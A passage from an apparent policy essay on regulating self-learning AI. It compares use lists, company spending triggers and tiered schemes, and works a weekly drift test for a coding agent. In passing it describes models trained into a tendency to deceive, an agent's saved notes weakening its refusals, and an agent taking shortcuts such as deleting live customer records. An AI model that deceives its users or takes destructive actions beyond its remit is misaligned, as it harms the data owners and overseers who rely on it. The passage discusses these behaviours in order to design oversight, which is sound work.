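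The American example is memorandum M-25-21, in which OMB, the White House's budget office, lists uses of AI that federal agencies must presume to be "high-impact". They include hiring, medical treatment, the movement of vehicles that could seriously injure someone, and the design or use of hazardous biological agents, which the AI Act's list leaves out. If a federal agency ran all 1,000 systems and used the design models for work on hazardous biological agents, the list would cover 250 systems, all except the coding agents. Some coding agents might still meet the general definition of "high-impact", for example if their output were a principal basis for decisions about critical infrastructure.

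An official who thinks a listed use isn't high-impact in a particular case can rebut the presumption by documenting the reasons and notifying the agency's chief AI officer. Small, short pilots are exempt if that officer certifies them. Having a person check the output isn't enough by itself to exempt a use, so an agency can't avoid oversight through approval in name only.

A use list depends on the foresight and priorities of whoever writes it. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the OMB list omits some uses from the Biden administration's version, including election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent, though neither became less risky when the administration changed. The EU updates its list more regularly, with the European Commission reviewing Annex III every year and able to add uses, but a harmful use can still go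 unlisted for some time after it appears.

Broad wording can also cause false alarms. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a "material impact" on access to jobs and services, and it defined "decision" very broadly. A small business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A similar rule would cover many of the 150 chatbots once somebody used them to draft a job description.

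Narrow wording can miss important systems. M-25-21 excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not cover a calculation like the one in Australia's Robodebt scheme, even if an agency used that calculation to decide who owed money.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers arise before anyone uses a model. If training gives a model a tendency to deceive, its customers can't easily detect or correct that, and some of them may be its victims. A rule about use would then put the duty on people who can do little to fulfill it. This argument is good for the most advanced models but weak for a CV-ranker, whose effects depend mostly on how an employer uses it.

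### Triggers based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developers of the most advanced AI as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. They think advanced AI is more like banking than medicine, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring and on the developer's security and staff. Once a drug company has shipped a pill, nothing the company does later will normally make that pill more dangerous. But a bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's internal controls fail, so regulators supervise the whole bank.

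Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on AI research and development aimed at models that can perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks". This is a generality test, but it applies to the purpose of the spending. A company that spent $2 billion on protein models alone would probably fall outside the clause.

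Suppose four developers above the $1 billion line made the models inside all the chatbots and coding agents. A company trigger would put duties on those four developers and none on the makers of the other 750 systems. The regulator would be supervising four companies instead of 250 products, so counting the 150 chatbots as false alarms would be misleading. Ball and Ramakrishnan intend the rule only for frontier AI and leave narrow systems to other laws, so it isn't fair to fault the rule for missing the CV-rankers and shuttles.

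A company-based rule is particularly useful for systems that keep changing because, unlike a rule that requires a report on each "new model", it does not have to define when an updated model becomes a new one. The developer could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems. Between those reports, it would also disclose major decisions likely to increase a system's abilities substantially.

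Learning would also complicate the main alternative, a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether all the computation used to run a model should count as training if the model keeps learning while people use it. If it should, a popular but weak model could eventually cross the threshold just by answering questions. If not, the law needs a way to distinguish training from use, and continual learning blurs that distinction.

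A developer could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one, and with so few frontier developers, this would be easy to spot. A harder problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule might then be inadequate, though they think it would still be necessary for the companies at the frontier. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly worry that the laws in California and New York, which focus on large developers, may miss highly capable agents from smaller firms.

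Users may also change a system after the developer has finished with it. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators could control how developers allow their models to change. Whether this would work depends partly on where the changed copies run. If the developer hosts each customer's copy, it can limit what the copy learns or switch learning off, but if the copy runs on the customer's own computer, the developer may never find out what it has learned. The 100 coding agents already pose a similar problem, because their developers control the models but the customers may hold the memory files.

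Some form of this trigger is already in use. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) counts three states with laws on frontier developers' safety practices and reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it hasn't specified. Oversight based on unspecified criteria may stop a dangerous model, but developers can't tell in advance which models it will affect, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats companies equally.

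### "Any of" and "all of"

A law can combine triggers in two basic ways. An "any of" rule covers a system that meets at least one trigger, so adding a trigger can only increase both correct catches and false alarms. An "all of" rule covers only systems that meet every trigger, so adding one can only reduce both.

| Rule | Systems it covers | Correct catches | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
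| Any of learning (broad sense), autonomy, generality and capability | All except CV-rankers | 200 | 650 | 150 |
| All of those four | Coding agents | 100 | 0 | 250 |
| Capability or intended use | Coding agents, design models, CV-rankers, shuttles, dosing tools | 350 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are again based on the original assumption that chatbots don't need oversight. The first rule covers 850 systems but misses every CV-ranker, because none of its four tests is about what people use a system for. The second rule has no false alarms, but a firm could escape it by deleting its agent's memory file and switching memory off. Removing learning from the second rule would close that loophole without changing any other result.

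The rule in the last row gets a perfect score largely because every system in the example that needs oversight has either a sensitive use or a dangerous skill, and the example assumes that testers always recognise the skill. If the capability tests instead found only 80 of the 100 coding agents and eight of the ten design models, and wrongly flagged 15 chatbots, the rule would have 328 correct catches, 15 false alarms and 22 misses. That is still far better than any single trigger in the table. The combination helps because its tests detect different sources of harm, whereas learning and autonomy raise largely the same false alarms.

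Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. An "any of" rule that includes a spending or compute test reduces this problem, because a large developer is covered whether or not it finds anything. An "all of" rule makes it worse, because the developer can stay outside the law by skipping one test.

A law can also count how many tests a system meets. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed tiers based on autonomy, generality and intelligence, where strong intelligence means matching a human expert on the tasks a system does best. In this table, a safety case is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptably low.

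| Strong in | Duties before training | Duties before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | None | None |
| One | None | Depend on risk and use, and may include a safety case |
| Two | Register with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Get a safety and security plan approved | A stricter safety case, covering matters such as a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |

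Above these tiers, Aguirre would ban any model that exceeds 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ operations per second when it runs, until countries agreed to lift the ban. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that are strong in all three properties, so a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive.

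The scheme handles one difficulty with autonomy well, because it counts a system as strongly autonomous if people can easily make it act without supervision. A firm therefore couldn't lower its coding agent's tier by switching approvals back on. The scheme doesn't treat learning as a separate property, but a significant ability to learn new tasks counts towards generality.

In the example, the coding agents would go in the top tier. The chatbots would probably share the one-property tier with the biological-design models, which are narrow and passive but very good at their task. That is an uncomfortable result, but Aguirre suggests an exception that would move an expert virology system up even if it were narrow and passive. No duties would apply to the CV-rankers if they were worse than an experienced recruiter. This is reasonable for a scheme aimed at large-scale disasters, but a country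 would need a separate law for hiring.

### Ways to tell when a system has changed too much

All these rules decide which systems the law covers or how strictly it treats them. Learning could separately serve as a reason to retest a covered system. M-25-21 already requires agencies to reassess a high-impact system after a "significant modification", a term broad enough to include learning. OMB defines it as a change that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading, and a change in where or how people use the system can also count. Agencies must also monitor these systems for changes after deployment.

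The definition does not specify how an agency would notice that an evaluation had become misleading. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests four designs that could help, and notes that none is fully developed. The table lists what each would probably involve.

| Design | What someone would measure | Who would pay | What privacy people would lose | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
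| Drift limit | How far test results have moved from the approved version's | The provider for the tests, the deployer for running them | Little, if only scores leave the deployer | Whether the tests detect the changes that matter |
| Update log | What the system learned, when and from whom | The provider for the software, the deployer for storage | A lot, because the log may contain conversations and customer data | Whether investigators can trace an accident to an entry |
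| Separation of stable and changeable parts | Whether the stable part is unchanged and still blocks dangerous actions | The provider, in design costs and lost flexibility | Almost none | Whether the stable part can keep the whole system safe |
| Continuous certification | Live behaviour, such as rates of refusals, errors and accidents | The regulator, probably through fees on companies | Potentially the most, if officials can see individual use | Nearly everything, including how quickly officials could act |

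Under a drift limit, testers can mostly keep a system from learning from its tests by testing a copy and then deleting that copy. This works if the system learns through a memory file and, if the provider cooperates, through changes to its weights. It won't help if test questions leak onto the internet and reach the system that way.

Testers might eventually measure a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. In a hypothetical example from the Oxford post, researchers identify 50 internal features that produce refusals and check them after every batch of updates. This could reveal a weakening safeguard before users noticed, but the tools don't exist yet. If an agent's weights are frozen, inspecting them would reveal no change, so testers would have to examine the model's internal activity while its saved notes were in the input.

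Update logs help assign blame, which matters more in Europe because the EU has no dedicated AI liability law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who joined renewed calls for such rules, discuss the gap left by the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive. A log is most useful for an agent that stores its lessons as text. For a model that trains on billions of words of user feedback, the log would show the feedback but not which sentence changed the model's behaviour. Logs can also conflict with privacy rights, because a customer who asks a company to delete personal data may be asking it to delete evidence.

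A stable component protects people only if the changeable one can't get around it. Keeping the two separate is fairly easy when the safeguard is outside the weights. The software firm could write a rule into its agent's scaffold that blocks every command to delete live data, whatever is in the agent's notes, and store that rule where the agent can't edit it. Separation is much harder if the safeguard is the model's own judgement. The weights in Shao and colleagues' coding agent didn't change, yet its saved strategies still weakened its refusals.

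Under continuous certification, an approval would remain valid only while monitoring showed acceptable behaviour. The regulator would need many skilled staff, and the EU's AI Office already has trouble hiring them. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the office had 125 employees in late 2025 for all its work, including research policy. It pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. METR, a private organisation, employs 30 people for the narrower job of testing advanced models, mainly for risks from agents.

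Privacy would be an equally serious constraint. An official might have to read a user's conversations to find out whether the assistant had started giving that user dangerous medical advice. Companies could instead send only totals, such as the number of refusals each day. That would protect users better, but a total could hide a serious change in a few people's assistants.

### A drift limit for the coding agent

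A drift limit is the easiest of the four designs to try on the software firm's coding agent, because the firm can copy the agent and its memory file. Suppose the provider supplies 200 programming tasks that run on a copy of the firm's servers. Each task includes a dangerous shortcut, such as deleting old customer records when a disk is full. With an empty memory, the agent takes the shortcut in 4 of the 200 tasks, or 2%. The firm sets the limit 5 percentage points higher, at 7%, so the agent fails if it takes the shortcut in more than 14 tasks.

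Every Friday, the firm copies the agent with its current notes, runs the copy on the tasks and then deletes it. If the agent's true rate is still 2%, the copy will almost never take 15 shortcuts by chance. If the notes have raised the rate to 10%, a single test will detect the problem about nine times in ten. A small rise could go unnoticed for weeks, because a threshold low enough to catch it quickly would cause constant false alarms.

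Suppose the agent takes 19 shortcuts one Friday. The firm restores the last memory file that passed and stops the agent from saving notes. The update log lists 64 notes written since that file was saved. The firm tests the agent with half of them, then keeps splitting whichever half contains the problem. Since 2⁶ = 64, six rounds can narrow the search to one note, perhaps "clearing old tables usually fixes a failed release". That was good advice on the test database where the agent learned it. The search is less reliable if chance affects a round's result, and it can fail if two notes are dangerous only in combination.

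At $2 a task, the weekly test costs $400, or about $21,000 a year. That is affordable for a firm with a team of engineers but not for a freelancer with one agent. The provider could reduce the cost for small customers by testing typical memory files itself, though it would then miss anything unusual in a particular customer's notes. The notes may include engineers' names and mistakes, but they can stay on the firm's servers. A regulator would need only the weekly score unless the agent failed the test.

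Nobody knows whether 200 invented shortcuts are a good guide to the ones the agent will meet in real work, and the 5-point limit is a guess. The test also covers only the situations its designers thought of. If an engineer connects the agent to the payment service on Tuesday, Friday's score may not change, because none of the tasks involves money. The firm would need a separate rule requiring a new assessment before it gives the agent a new tool, a new model or less supervision. It might also test after every 50 new notes instead of every Friday, since an agent can write more notes in one busy day than in a quiet month.
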